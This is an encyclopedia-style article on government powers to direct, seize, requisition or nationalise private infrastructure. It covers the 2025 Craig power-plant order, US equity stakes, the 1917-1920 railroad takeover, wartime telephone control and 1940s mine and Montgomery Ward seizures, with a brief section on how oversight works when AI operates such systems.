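# Government emergency powers to seize or direct privately operated infrastructure

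## What it means to seize, requisition or direct infrastructure

Many states have laws that let them take over privately run infrastructure in a war or emergency, or tell its owners how to run it. Since 1914 governments have used such powers on railroads, telephone lines, mines, steelworks and power stations. The powers differ in whether they give the state ownership or control of operations. The US government, for example, ran the railroads between 1917 and 1920 while private shareholders kept their stock. A government that takes ownership of a railroad may still be unable to run it if none of its officials know how to dispatch trains.

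Legal title means ownership or formal authority that courts recognise, whether or not the holder can control the system in practice. Effective control means the ability to make a system do something, or stop, in time to matter. Emergency laws mostly confer title, possession or the right to give orders. Running a railway, for example, also takes people, supplies and equipment, which a signed order does not provide.

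### The forms of intervention

The table lists forms of intervention from lightest to heaviest. It shows the usual arrangement, but some statutes depart from it, most often in how they treat losses.

| Form | Who holds title | Who gives the orders | Who carries the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction order | The owner | The government sets a task or a ban; the operator runs the system | The owner, or its customers through higher prices |
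| Priority order | The owner | The government decides which contract comes first; the company does the work | The government pays for what it buys; other customers wait |
| Allocation | The owner, until sale | The government decides who receives the goods or services, and on what conditions | Buyers who go without, and sometimes the seller |
| Seizure | The owner | The government, often through the existing managers | Often disputed; the government usually owes payment for the use |
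| Requisition | The government if it takes the property outright; the owner if it takes only the use | The government | The government pays compensation; the owner bears any shortfall |
| Nationalisation | The state | The state, through managers it keeps or appoints | The state from then on; the former owner bears any shortfall in the price |

A direction order leaves a facility's owners and operators in place. On 30 December 2025 the US Energy Department ordered the owners of a coal-fired generating unit in Craig, Colorado, which they had planned to retire by the next day, to keep it available to run. The order ran until 30 March 2026, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2025), and *Order No. 202-26-31* later renewed it. Tri-State Generation and Transmission Association, a not-for-profit cooperative, continued to operate the unit for itself and four other owners,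 and continued to pay for it. Tri-State (2025) warned that its members would bear the cost unless it found a way to share it across the region. Utility Dive reported an estimate of about $21 million for running the unit for 90 days, made by the consultancy Grid Strategies for the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The actual cost could be lower because the order required the unit to be available, not to run constantly. The owners may ask federal regulators for rates that recover the money, but that would shift the loss to electricity customers, not the Treasury.

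Priority orders and allocation both come from one section of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*. It lets the president require a capable company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence, and to perform it ahead of all others. The section excludes employment contracts, so the president can require a factory to fill an order for a turbine first, but cannot use the same power to make an engineer take a job installing it.

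Allocation goes further. It lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise cause appreciable hardship in that market. President Trump made these findings for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020, and gave the health secretary authority over their distribution.

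In a seizure, officials take possession of the property. American law often makes seizure the penalty for failing to fill a government order. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, enacted in 1948, lets the president order goods for the armed forces from any plant or mine able to produce them. If the company refuses or fails to deliver, the president may take immediate possession and operate the plant through any government agency. A company can therefore lose its plant even if it tries to fill the order but misses the deadline, although only wilful refusal can lead to prison. The United States must pay "fair and just compensation" as rental. The section makes no provision for finding people who can run the plant. The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* also allows seizure for non-compliance, but only in war or when war is imminent.

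The president can take over a dam without waiting for a refusal. The U.S. Code's *Temporary use by Government of project works for national safety* (2015) covers hydroelectric projects that hold a federal licence. Once the president states in writing that the country's safety requires it, the government may occupy a project and manage it for as long as he thinks necessary before handing it back. It owes the owner a reasonable peacetime profit, rather than any higher wartime profit, plus the cost of restoring the property, less the value of any useful improvements.

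Requisition is the compulsory taking of property, or of its use, for a public purpose, usually in return for payment. It overlaps with seizure, and lawyers do not always distinguish the two. A government that requisitions coal takes ownership because it will burn the coal. If it requisitions a ship for six months, it takes only the use of the ship and must return it afterward.

Nationalisation transfers ownership of the business itself, normally with no date for its return. Britain nationalised British Steel on 16 July 2026 under an Act that had received royal assent earlier that week, according to The News International's *UK government nationalizes British Steel, bringing company under public ownership* (2026). Associated Press' *U.K. nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation’s steelmaking capacity* (2026) reports that the Chinese owner, Jingye, had moved to shut the plant's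 blast furnaces. Jingye demanded compensation within the week, according to Associated Press' *Chinese company demands compensation from UK over British Steel nationalisation* (2026).

### Buying shares

A state can also acquire title by purchase, which requires no emergency. The United States long preferred grants and tax incentives and generally avoided owning stakes in companies, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. That changed in 2025. In August, the chipmaker Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million of its shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake.

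Klaassen (2026) writes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the purchase made the government Intel's largest single shareholder, and that much of the $8.9 billion came from grants it had already promised Intel but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At least on paper, these terms are a poor fit for Klaassen's description of the new stakes as bids for control. An essay from the LPE Project, a forum for legal scholars, describes the structure as "capital without control, ownership without governance".

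In US Steel, by contrast, the government holds a "golden share", which carries vetoes over certain business decisions but no ordinary economic interest, according to the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard*. Trump used the share within months of getting it, after US Steel announced a pause in production at its works in Granite City, Illinois, according to a Cato commentary. The government therefore has fewer formal powers over Intel, of which it owns a tenth, than over US Steel, in which it has no conventional stake. But formal powers are only part of its influence over these companies. The same commentary, from a libertarian think tank hostile to these deals, argues that Intel agreed under pressure after Trump called for its chief executive to resign.

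By 1 December 2026 the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump had also reportedly raised the idea of investing in Nvidia, the AI chip maker. Hillman's *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a Council on Foreign Relations tracker, lists 48 deals worth $30.3 billion. Such totals differ partly because the trackers count different things. The Cato dashboard lists each company once and includes warrants, which are rights to buy shares later and confer no ownership until exercised. It leaves out investments by the federal development bank, which Hillman includes.

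The government's legal authority to take stakes in companies is disputed. Peter Harrell, a lawyer quoted in the LPE Project essay, thinks it has "colorable legal authority" to do so far more often than it used to. Press (2026), who examines only the Defense Department in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, is more sceptical. The Pentagon took 15 percent of the rare-earths company MP Materials, among other holdings, without ever stating which law allowed it, and Press finds the likely justifications weak.

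### Legal authority and compensation

A government needs a firmer legal basis to compel an owner than to buy from one, because the owner has not agreed. If an official has no power to give an order, the owner can refuse it and ask a court to return the plant. President Truman had to give up the steel mills in 1952 after the Supreme Court found no authority for his seizure in statute or in the Constitution. Presidents who could point to a statute fared better. EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court* counts more than fifty property seizures during the Second World War under laws passed by Congress.

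Even when the US government has legal authority to take private property, it must pay the owner. *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that the power to take private property for public use, called eminent domain, is older than the US Constitution. The Fifth Amendment requires payment when the government uses this power, stating that private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation" (National Constitution Center, *Fifth Amendment*).

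Justia's *Just Compensation* quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that compensation is required so that the public as a whole, rather than a few people, bears public burdens. The owner should receive "a full and perfect equivalent for the property taken". That standard is harder to apply to a factory in wartime than to a field, because the emergency has distorted prices and the government may be the only customer. Temporary seizures also raise the question of who bears operating losses. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government bear part of the losses at a coal mine it had seized. Other countries need not follow the American rule, and British emergency regulations can provide for taking property with or without payment.

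Direction orders are harder to classify as takings, since the government takes neither title nor possession. Two of the Craig owners, Tri-State and Platte River Power Authority, nevertheless argue in their *Request for Clarification and for Rehearing* (2026) that they have suffered one. They contend that forcing them to repair and keep open a unit they had chosen to close amounts to a physical occupation of their property. They add that the order disrupts their investments in replacement power and that neither of them was short of electricity. Their argument has some force, because an owner who may not close a plant has lost an ordinary right of ownership. But utilities have always operated under heavy regulation, and the order provides a way to recover costs through rates. If the owners' view prevailed, the government would owe compensation for the lightest form of intervention, as it does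 for the heavier ones.

### Four conditions of effective control

Effective control of infrastructure depends on access, know-how, continuity and verification. The Craig power station unit illustrates all four, and how much the government relied on the operator for them.

Access means being able to reach the controls. At a power station, that requires getting through the gates and into the control room, and having the keys to locked equipment and the passwords to the computers that run the boiler and turbine. The Energy Department asked for none of these at Craig. It told Tri-State to run the unit when either of two regional grid bodies called for it, and Tri-State's staff kept the keys. If the department had seized the station, a court could have confirmed its right to enter, but officials would still have needed someone to give them the passwords.

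Know-how is the ability of people on hand to operate the system. Unit 1 has run since 1980, and its owners had put off optional maintenance since 2019 because they expected to close it. It had broken down several times. A valve failure put it out of action on 19 December 2025, and it was still broken eleven days later when the government ordered it to be available. Tri-State and its co-owners repaired it, and Tri-State (2026) reported it available by 20 January. By then, three weeks of the 90-day emergency order had passed, even though the operator was willing and its staff knew the plant.

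To keep running after the first day, a station also needs fuel, spare parts, money for wages, and a grid connection. The main problem at Craig was coal. One of the two nearby mines that had supplied the station had stopped mining, and the other was due to stop during 2026. Tri-State had stockpiled enough coal to run the station's other two units until their retirement dates, but none for Unit 1. It had also built a 145-megawatt replacement plant about 26 miles away that relies on much of the same transmission equipment, so keeping Unit 1 connected might force it to cut the new plant's output at busy times.

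Verification means that officials can tell whether the operator is obeying. The order required Tri-State to report daily to the Energy Department on its compliance. The accuracy of such reports depends on the operator's honesty and its instruments. Power output is easy to check independently because the grid operator can meter it. Availability is harder to check because officials in Washington cannot easily tell an idle unit that could start tomorrow from one with a broken valve. The surest test is to have the operator start it.

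Tri-State says it has a policy of full compliance, and it carried out the order while disputing it through legal channels. The government relied largely on that cooperation. If the operator had been hostile or absent, the department would still have had its legal authority but might not have gotten any electricity.

### Degrees of AI operation

In an AI-operated system, AI makes most of the routine operating decisions and people supervise or step in. How closely they can supervise matters a lot, and the same power station could use AI in quite different ways.

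Suppose first that the AI at a power station only advises. It forecasts demand and recommends an output of 300 megawatts, and a shift engineer either sets the controls to match or ignores the recommendation. People still make the decisions, so the station does not count as AI-operated. A government that takes it over needs mostly the same things it would have needed in 1950, namely the building, the fuel and the engineers' cooperation.

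The position changes when the AI acts under supervision, because it then sets the power station's output, schedules repairs and orders coal itself, while the engineer watches a screen and can override it. The override is useful only if the engineer can recognise a bad decision and then run the station without the AI. Staff can lose the ability to run it themselves, known as manual fallback, if they rarely practise. Some of the know-how has also moved out of the control room, and may now be in a model that a separate company, the provider, hosts on computers in another state or country. An order addressed to the station's owner does not by itself give officials possession of those computers.

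AI can also act faster than people can check. A system that balances thousands of batteries against the grid's frequency may make many adjustments in the time an engineer takes to read one. Protective relays have long disconnected faulty lines in a fraction of a second, but a simple relay follows a fixed rule that an engineer can read and test in advance. A large AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers fixed in training, and engineers cannot read a comparable rule off them. Officials in charge of such a system could set limits beforehand, examine the records afterwards or order a shutdown, but they could not approve each action as it happened. If the AI also wrote the records, officials would need meters or logs outside its control to check whether it had kept to the limits.

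## The railroad takeover of 1917 to 1920

When governments took over railways in the First World War, most of the people who ran them, from the signal box to the head office, kept their jobs. Britain acted first, when war broke out in August 1914. It used the Regulation of the Forces Act 1871, which allowed a minister to take control of railways in an emergency by issuing a warrant that lasted one week, and the government kept renewing the warrants. It left operations to the Railway Executive Committee, a group of general managers from the largest companies, which had been preparing for the task since 1912. Each company kept its staff and shareholders, and the government guaranteed it roughly its 1913 net income. State control lasted until 1921.

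The United States entered the war in April 1917 and tried for eight months to manage without compulsion.

### The congestion of 1917

By early November 1917, more than 180,000 loaded freight cars stood at East Coast ports, according to the magazine Financial History (2024). Shippers elsewhere were short of about 148,000 empty cars. Cars carrying export goods and army supplies east waited at the piers for ships, so too few returned empty. Many of the ships were waiting for coal, which was stuck in the same traffic. Shippers worsened the shortage by holding on to any empty car they could get. Financial History reports that the shortage had already passed 114,000 cars at the end of 1916, after a year in which freight traffic grew by 32 percent.

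Five railroad executives formed the Railroads' War Board within days of the American declaration of war. They wanted to coordinate the lines and, according to *The Railway Control Act* (Groff, 2021), to keep the government from doing it for them. The board had some success at first by stopping shipments to the most congested places and moving only fully loaded cars. By July the number of cars stuck at the ports had fallen to 60,000 and the shortage of empty cars to 33,000, but both rose again in the autumn. In late November the board ordered companies east of Chicago to pool their locomotives, cars, terminals and tracks.

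A voluntary board had little power over a company that stood to lose business by handing freight to a competitor. Federal law also restricted pooling between competitors. Nearly a fifth of the railroad companies were bankrupt, so many could not pay for the extra locomotives and sidings the traffic required. In early December the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, told Congress that voluntary action would not be enough. It said the government could either suspend most antitrust law so that the companies could operate as one, or take possession of the railroads.

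### The proclamation and the Federal Control Act

President Woodrow Wilson chose to take possession of the railroads, using authority Congress had given him sixteen months earlier in the Army Appropriations Act of 29 August 1916. A clause of the act, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Northern Pac. Ry. Co. v. North Dakota* (1919), allowed him in wartime to take over any transportation system to move troops and supplies, or to meet almost any other need that the emergency created.

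Wilson signed the proclamation on 26 December 1917. It took effect at noon two days later "without further act or notice", so officials did not have to occupy railroad property to complete the seizure. It covered the railroads' terminals, warehouses, sleeping cars, steamship lines and telegraph wires as well as the trains. Wilson put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge as Director General of Railroads, with power to override federal and state regulators. The proclamation let the companies' officers, directors and employees stay in their posts until McAdoo ordered otherwise.

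The U.S. Congress (1918) settled the terms nearly three months after the takeover, in the Federal Control Act of 21 March. The Act set out how the government would pay the owners and provided a fund of $500 million for expenses and equipment. Anyone who knowingly obstructed federal operation of the railroads faced up to two years in prison. The Act also required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty, in substantially as good repair as it had found them.

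### The payment formula

The Act allowed the president to guarantee each railroad an annual payment no higher than its average annual operating income for the three years to 30 June 1917. Operating income is roughly what remains of a railroad's revenue after running costs and taxes. The Interstate Commerce Commission calculated the average, and its figure was final for the purpose of the agreement.

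Suppose that an invented company, the Prairie and Lakes Railroad, had these results:

| Year to 30 June | Revenue | Running costs and taxes | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | $40 million | $32 million | $8 million |
| 1916 | $48 million | $37 million | $11 million |
| 1917 | $52 million | $41 million | $11 million |

The line's average operating income is (8 + 11 + 11) ÷ 3, or $10 million, and the government pays the company that amount each year. In 1918 the line takes in $60 million, but higher wages and more expensive coal push its costs to $56 million. It earns $4 million, so the government has to cover the other $6 million. If the line had earned $13 million, the government would have kept the extra $3 million. In either case, the company receives about $21.7 million over the 26 months from January 1918 to February 1920. If it also spends $2 million of its own money on a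 new, government-approved freight yard, it earns a return on that sum at a rate set by the president. At 6 percent, that would add $120,000 a year.

A company that rejected the government's terms still lost control of its railroad. The president could pay it up to 90 percent of the estimated amount, or $9 million a year for the Prairie and Lakes, while it pursued the rest before a board of three referees and then the Court of Claims. He could also agree to a different figure if a railroad's three years had been so abnormal that using their average would be plainly unfair.

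Owners complained about the choice of years. Burns calls them lean in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*, a page on a railroad history site, and notes that more than 40,000 miles of line had been in default or receivership by 1915. But the period also included 1916, when the industry's operating income rose by 23 percent. Fair or not, the formula removed one of the obstacles that had defeated the War Board, because once a company's income was fixed, its shareholders lost nothing when the government sent freight over a competitor's tracks.

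### How McAdoo directed two million workers

Financial History credits McAdoo with understanding that the government could not direct more than two million railroad workers on its own. He divided the country into seven regions and gave each to an experienced railroad executive with wide discretion. District directors ranked below these regional directors, and federal managers ranked below the district directors. Each federal manager ran a large railroad or a group of smaller ones. Claussen writes in the encyclopedia entry *Railroad Administration, U.S.* that the federal manager was usually an officer of the company whose line he ran, and that each property generally kept its own staff and administration. The new Railroad Administration announced this structure on 9 February 1918, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*.

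McAdoo made the regional directors and operating managers give up their positions with the companies. "No man can serve two masters", he wrote in *Report to the President* (McAdoo, 1918). Many company officers joined the government on these terms. Others stayed with the companies to look after the interests of shareholders and creditors, and McAdoo told them that they no longer had any part in running trains.

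The federal government added only a small layer of management to the railroads. According to McAdoo's report, 2,325 railroad officers earned at least $5,000 a year under private control. Under federal control, there were 1,925 on the individual railroads and 136 in the regional and Washington offices. McAdoo claimed to have cut 400 posts, but the net reduction was 264 because his figure left out the 136 new ones.

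Under the Federal Control Act, the railroads' revenue became the property of the United States. Unless the president ordered otherwise, the same railroad officers continued to hold the money, keep the accounts and pay the bills.

Of the four conditions of effective control, McAdoo had access and know-how almost at once, because the people who already had them now worked for him. The government added the authority to order one railroad to carry another's freight, which the War Board could not do reliably, and money that it could lend to a struggling company to buy a locomotive. Verification was also easier than it would have been for outsiders, because a regional director who had spent his career on the railroads could recognise an implausible report from a freight yard.

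The takeover depended on railroad staff being willing to work for the government. McAdoo led them during a popular war, raised their pay and guaranteed their former employers an income. His experience is therefore weak evidence of how a government would manage if the experts refused to help or were too few.

### What central control changed

One of the most useful reforms dealt with the jam at the ports. Under what Claussen calls a permit system, a shipper could not load a car until he gave an assurance that someone would unload it at its destination. This kept cars from setting out for piers that had no room for them.

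The Administration also told railroads to ignore a shipper's chosen route if another was faster. McAdoo reported that a new route from the oil fields at Casper, Wyoming, to Montana and Washington State was 880 miles shorter. In Chicago, 40 railroads had to share terminals and yards. In New York, Baltimore and Ohio passengers could now use the Pennsylvania Railroad's station in Manhattan instead of crossing the Hudson by ferry. The government cut duplicate passenger trains, which saved about 47 million train-miles a year in the East and West combined and freed locomotives and track for freight.

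Standardizing equipment took longer. Railroads had reportedly been using 2,023 different styles of freight car, and crews repairing a car far from its home railroad often had to telegraph for parts. McAdoo's engineers settled on twelve designs for freight cars and twelve for locomotives, and the government ordered 100,000 of the cars. Manufacturers built about 1,850 of the standard locomotives, by Burns's count, but finished the first only in July 1918, four months before the armistice. The designs mattered more in peacetime because railroads kept ordering copies.

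McAdoo quickly raised wages, with increases of up to 43 percent for the lowest-paid workers, calculated on their 1915 pay, and nothing for those already earning $250 a month. He recognised a basic eight-hour day, which the commission advising him had wanted to leave until after the war. He also ordered that women and Black workers receive the same pay as white men for similar work. According to McAdoo, private managers had not generally given Black workers equal pay.

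### The cost and the dispute over results

McAdoo raised freight rates by an average of 25 percent to cover wages, fuel and supplies, though he admitted that his estimate of the effect was "more or less conjectural". The new rates began in June 1918, but the wage increases were backdated to January, so the government had to cover five months of higher wages without the added revenue.

Time magazine reported that James C. Davis, a later Director General, told President Coolidge in the 1920s that expenses had exceeded receipts by an estimated $1,123.5 million over the 26 months of federal control. Congress had also guaranteed the companies' earnings for six months after the railroads were returned to them, which cost another $536 million. Claussen gives almost the same figure as Davis, $1.12 billion, but as the government's total spending, which he says went mostly on improvements and equipment.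 Davis's description is more convincing, because he was responsible for settling the accounts. Money that the government advanced for improvements was in any case a loan, which the Act required the railroads to repay with interest.

It is harder to judge whether the country got good value. McAdoo reported in September 1918 that the excess of loaded cars on the eastern lines, 180,000 when he took charge, was gone. On its own, this is weak evidence, because the War Board had also reduced the congestion by the summer of 1917, but it returned in the autumn. The armistice came on 11 November 1918, before the new system faced a second wartime winter. The coal figures are better evidence. In the first four weeks of July 1918, the railroads moved 113,198 more carloads of coal than in the same weeks of 1917, when the War Board was at its most effective.

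McAdoo also reported that freight traffic in April 1918 was 8.9 percent higher than a year earlier, measured in ton-miles (one ton carried one mile). The average carload was 14.4 percent heavier. For the whole of 1918, however, traffic was only about 1.8 percent above 1917, according to figures from the transport scholar William J. Cunningham that Burns cites. Still, 1917 had been the busiest year on record, and the railroads exceeded it while running fewer train-miles. Central control thus seems to have modestly increased the output of the same network. No one can say how much of that gain required the government to take possession of the railroads, since the Commission's other remedy, suspending antitrust law, might have achieved part of it.

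McAdoo and his successor, Walker Hines, asked Congress for five more years to test unified operation in peacetime. The unions preferred permanent public ownership, and the companies wanted their railroads back. The 1918 Act's deadline for returning the railroads had not begun to run, because it depended on a peace treaty and the Senate did not ratify one (National Constitution Center, *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation’s railroads*, 2021). But the Act allowed the president to return them sooner, and Wilson chose to do so. The Transportation Act of 1920 ended federal control at 12.01 a.m. on 1 March.

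The owners claimed $768 million in damages, arguing that the government had neglected maintenance. In 1920, their first year back in control, net earnings of the large railroads fell to $62 million from $516 million in 1919, according to the *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921). Critics of federal control could blame the wages and worn track it had left behind, while its defenders could answer that private managers had done no better with the same costs. In *Financial History*, Martorelli (2024) calls the experiment "reasonably successful" but controversial. The Railroad Administration formally existed until 1939, mainly to settle accounts and claims.

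### Telephones, telegraphs and the Supreme Court

Congress gave Wilson similar power over telephones and telegraphs in a joint resolution of 16 July 1918. He used it six days later, and the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, took possession at midnight on 31 July. As with the railroads, Burleson could work through the existing owners and managers. Under contracts made in October, the government took the telephone companies' revenue and paid them agreed amounts, backdated to the takeover. It returned the lines at the end of July 1919.

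Telephone users noticed the change mainly in their bills. In December 1918, a month after the armistice, Burleson ordered new rates. One set of increases raised the local telephone revenue of the Bell System, the dominant company, by about 14 percent, according to the Purple Motes blog post *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010). Bell would otherwise have had to seek approval state by state. The government also paid $9.2 million to Bell and $5.2 million to other telephone and telegraph companies to cover deficits under federal control.

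State governments objected to the federal rates because they had previously set the rates for calls and rail journeys within their borders. North Dakota's courts ordered McAdoo's successor to charge the state's lower railroad rates, and South Dakota's courts blocked Burleson's telephone rates. The Supreme Court reversed both decisions on 2 June 1919. In the railroad case, Chief Justice Edward White held that Congress had given the federal government "a complete possession and control", which included the power to set every rate.

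These rulings were less thorough than they might appear. In the North Dakota case, the parties agreed that Congress had the power to pass the law and disputed only its meaning. In the telephone case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dakota Cent. Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the challengers did dispute Congress's power, but White replied that the railroad ruling had already settled the point. The challengers also argued that conditions in July 1918 had not justified a takeover, and they questioned the government's motives. White refused to consider either complaint, calling them "beyond the reach of judicial power". Under a statute like this one, a wartime president did not have to prove to a court that a seizure was necessary. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented without giving reasons.

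The owners had little reason to join the court disputes over rates. Northern Pacific and the telephone companies told the courts that they had no stake in the rates because the government collected the revenue and paid them an agreed sum. The steel companies that sued in 1952 had no such agreement.

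## Mines, factories and strikes, 1941 to 1951

Most of the staff who ran the railroads in 1918 were willing to work for McAdoo. But in the 1940s, presidents usually seized a business because its workers had stopped work or its management had rejected terms set by the government. Most government takeovers of private companies in the first half of the century involved labour disputes that threatened military goods or energy supplies, according to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*.

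Presidents seldom had to force manufacturers to take war orders, which paid well. Brinley (1967), in *Government and Labor*, puts business profits at more than $9 billion a year from 1942 to 1945, compared with $4.9 billion in 1939. Strikes were a bigger threat to production. Union membership grew from 8.9 million in 1940 to 14.7 million in 1945, while wage controls kept unions and employers from settling pay on their own. The National War Labor Board, a federal agency, ruled on their disputes instead. If an employer or union ignored a ruling, the president could, as a last resort, take over the business and apply the ruling himself.

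*Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (Blackman, 1967), the standard count, lists 71 seizures in American history, most of them between 1941 and 1951, and examines how the government enforced contested rulings in 49 of the 71. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) counts more than four dozen seizures in labour disputes alone during the Second World War, usually of firms that made war materials. The economist Robert Higgs, writing for the Independent Institute, counts 28 between April 1945 and August 1946, some of them before the war ended. One seizure could cover a single factory or a whole industry, such as meatpacking, so these totals are a poor measure of how much industry the government took over.

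### The War Labor Disputes Act

From 1940, the U.S. president could seize a plant whose owner failed to fill a compulsory government order. Congress extended that power to strikes in the War Labor Disputes Act (Smith–Connally Act) of 25 June 1943, which it passed over President Roosevelt's veto. The Act covered any plant, mine or facility equipped to produce anything the war effort required or could use. Before seizing one, the president had to investigate and then proclaim that a labour disturbance had interrupted its operation, that the interruption would unduly delay the war effort, and that seizure was necessary to keep it running.

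The government had to return the property within 60 days of restoring its earlier output. The Act's powers expired six months after the president proclaimed the end of hostilities.

A seizure froze wages and other terms of employment. The agency running the plant, or a majority of the plant's workers, could then ask the War Labor Board for a change, which took effect if the president approved it. Strikers could therefore win their demands without their employer's consent, although the seizure itself did not grant them.

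Once the government had possession of a mine or factory, anyone who encouraged or directed a strike there, or paid strike benefits, faced a fine of up to $5,000 and a year in prison. But the Act expressly protected individuals who merely stopped working, so prosecutors could not charge the thousands of miners who stayed at home.

In plants the government had not seized, the Act required unions to give notice of a serious dispute and workers to stay on the job for 30 days, after which the workers voted on whether to allow a stoppage. Len De Caux of the union newspaper CIO News complained that the Act encouraged strikes by setting out when unions could call them, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*.

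### The coal mines in 1943

Roosevelt seized the coal mines eight weeks before the Act became law. On 1 May 1943, with a national strike looming, he ordered the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, to take possession of any mine where a stoppage had begun or was threatened. Ickes took most of the country's mines the same day. The U.S. Supreme Court later described how the government tried to convince everyone that it was really in charge. It made mine officials agree to act as its agents and required every mine to fly the American flag and display placards reading "United States Property". It also told miners that digging coal was a public duty. The managers stayed in their posts, as on the railroads.

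The miners struck anyway. In June, Ickes announced that the government, as operator, would fine 530,000 miners a dollar a day for a five-day strike and give the money to charity, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *New Agreement* (1943). The fines would have totaled $2.65 million.

John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, ordered his members back to work later that month, as Congress prepared to override Roosevelt's veto. Time reported that more than 500,000 returned, for the third time in two months and still without a contract. The first people charged under the new Act were 30 minor union officers and members, not Lewis.

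In May 1944 the War Labor Board approved a wage agreement between Lewis and 70 percent of the operators of bituminous (soft coal) mines. By then the dispute had lasted a year and led to four general strikes, according to Papers Past's *Coal Wage Agreement*. Government possession of the mines may have shortened these strikes, since the miners returned to work each time, but it did not prevent further strikes.

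### Montgomery Ward

Montgomery Ward was a mail-order retailer with about 600 stores and 78,000 employees. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions. In 1943 he refused to renew the union contract at the company's main Chicago warehouse or to obey the War Labor Board, and in April 1944 the union went on strike. Avery's lawyers argued that selling clothes and farm supplies was not war work. But Waxman and Weitzman point out that the company had promoted itself as essential to the war and then obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce goods.

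Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to seize the Chicago properties on 25 April. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, objected to using soldiers as shop clerks, but almost four dozen went in. When Avery refused to leave his office, two of them carried him out in front of a news photographer. In a Gallup poll, about 60 percent of Americans said the seizure was a mistake.

With Avery gone, the government held the headquarters but had little control over the business. Avery could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone, and the Commerce Department only "nominally" ran the company (American Heritage Center, 2018). Officials returned the properties on 9 May, after the workers had held a union election and gone back to work.

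Avery had not changed his mind, and a strike at the company's Detroit stores led Roosevelt to send the Army in December. In his *Statement on the Seizure of Montgomery Ward Co. Properties*, Roosevelt said that the company could not set aside wartime policies because Avery disliked the government's procedure for labour disputes. This time the officer in charge, Major General Joseph Byron, left Avery at his desk and took the office next door. Time's *The Army's Here Again* describes how Byron and his staff used a pay telephone down the hall for a day while Army technicians installed a switchboard. Company officials refused to hand over the books, so officers searched until they found them. Avery told reporters that he was still running the company, but by the end of the week he had no work to do.

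The Army could run the headquarters without Avery because it had the records, the telephones and enough staff willing to carry on. But the order gave it authority over properties in only seven cities by Time's list, or nine according to Waxman and Weitzman, while the chain operated in 47 states. The order did not cover the company's factories, according to the federal district court's opinion in *United States v. Montgomery*. One of them, which made aircraft parts in Springfield, Illinois, had been under separate government control since May.

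The district court also ruled that the seizure was unlawful. An appeals court reversed that ruling, holding that "production" in the 1943 Act included handling and transporting goods. The government returned the properties on 18 October 1945, after the Army had held them for more than nine months, and the Supreme Court then ordered the lower court to dismiss the case as moot.

### The Krug–Lewis agreement of 1946

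The soft-coal contract ran out on 1 April 1946, and the miners stopped work. President Truman had not yet proclaimed the end of hostilities, so he could still use the 1943 Act, and he seized the mines on 21 May. Eight days later Julius Krug, who had succeeded Ickes as interior secretary, signed an agreement with Lewis at the White House. Wieck (1947), in *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest*, reprints it in full. Its main terms were:

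| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Pay | An extra $1.85 a day, and time and a half for a sixth consecutive day |
| Vacation | A payment of $100 for a full year's work |
| Safety rules | A federal safety code, with power for the government to discipline or replace a manager who broke it |
| Immediate danger | A union committee at each mine could require the manager to remove miners from an unsafe area |
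| Welfare and retirement | Mines paid 5 cents per ton of coal into a fund; the government and the union's president each chose a trustee, and those two chose a third |
| Medical care | Miners' existing wage deductions went into a fund under trustees appointed by the union's president |
| Duration | As long as the government held the mines |

The agreement ended the strike. The mine owners were not parties to it, and they protested the next day that it would ruin the industry. They particularly objected to the safety code and the welfare fund, which had been among the main disputes in the spring. Mary van Kleeck, who wrote the introduction to Wieck's book, described the federal administrator as "a kind of chief personnel manager" for the whole industry. The owners kept the profits, paid the taxes and went on managing their mines.

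The safety code tested whether the government could change how those managers worked. On 25 March 1947 a dust explosion killed 111 of the 142 miners working in a mine at Centralia, Illinois. Citing federal Bureau of Mines figures, Lewis said that inspectors had found 46,521 violations of the code in 1,723 inspections since the previous July. Only two mines complied fully. The count does not separate trivial faults from deadly ones, but inspectors had reported dangerous conditions at Centralia before the explosion.

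Krug could replace managers and had good information about what they were doing wrong. On 3 April, nine days after the disaster, he closed 518 of the roughly 2,500 mines under federal control. A spokesman for the Illinois owners blamed the six-day week, which he said left too little time for maintenance. If he was right, the government's demand for coal had made its own safety code harder to follow.

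### The strike of November 1946 and the contempt fines

Lewis had tried to reopen the agreement in October 1946, relying on a clause in the miners' 1945 contract that let either side call for talks and later end the contract. The government replied that the clause no longer applied because the new agreement ran for as long as the government held the mines. Krug told Lewis to take his demands to the owners, since the government was "only the interim custodian of these properties". Lewis answered that the owners had no standing under the agreement. On 15 November he gave notice that the agreement would end at midnight on 20 November.

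Miners by custom did not work without a contract, so the notice amounted to a strike call. On 18 November, Judge T. Alan Goldsborough ordered Lewis and the union not to keep the notice in effect or encourage a strike. They ignored the order, and by 21 November most of the country's soft-coal production had stopped. Railroads cut passenger services, some cities dimmed their lights, and the Capitol dome went dark.

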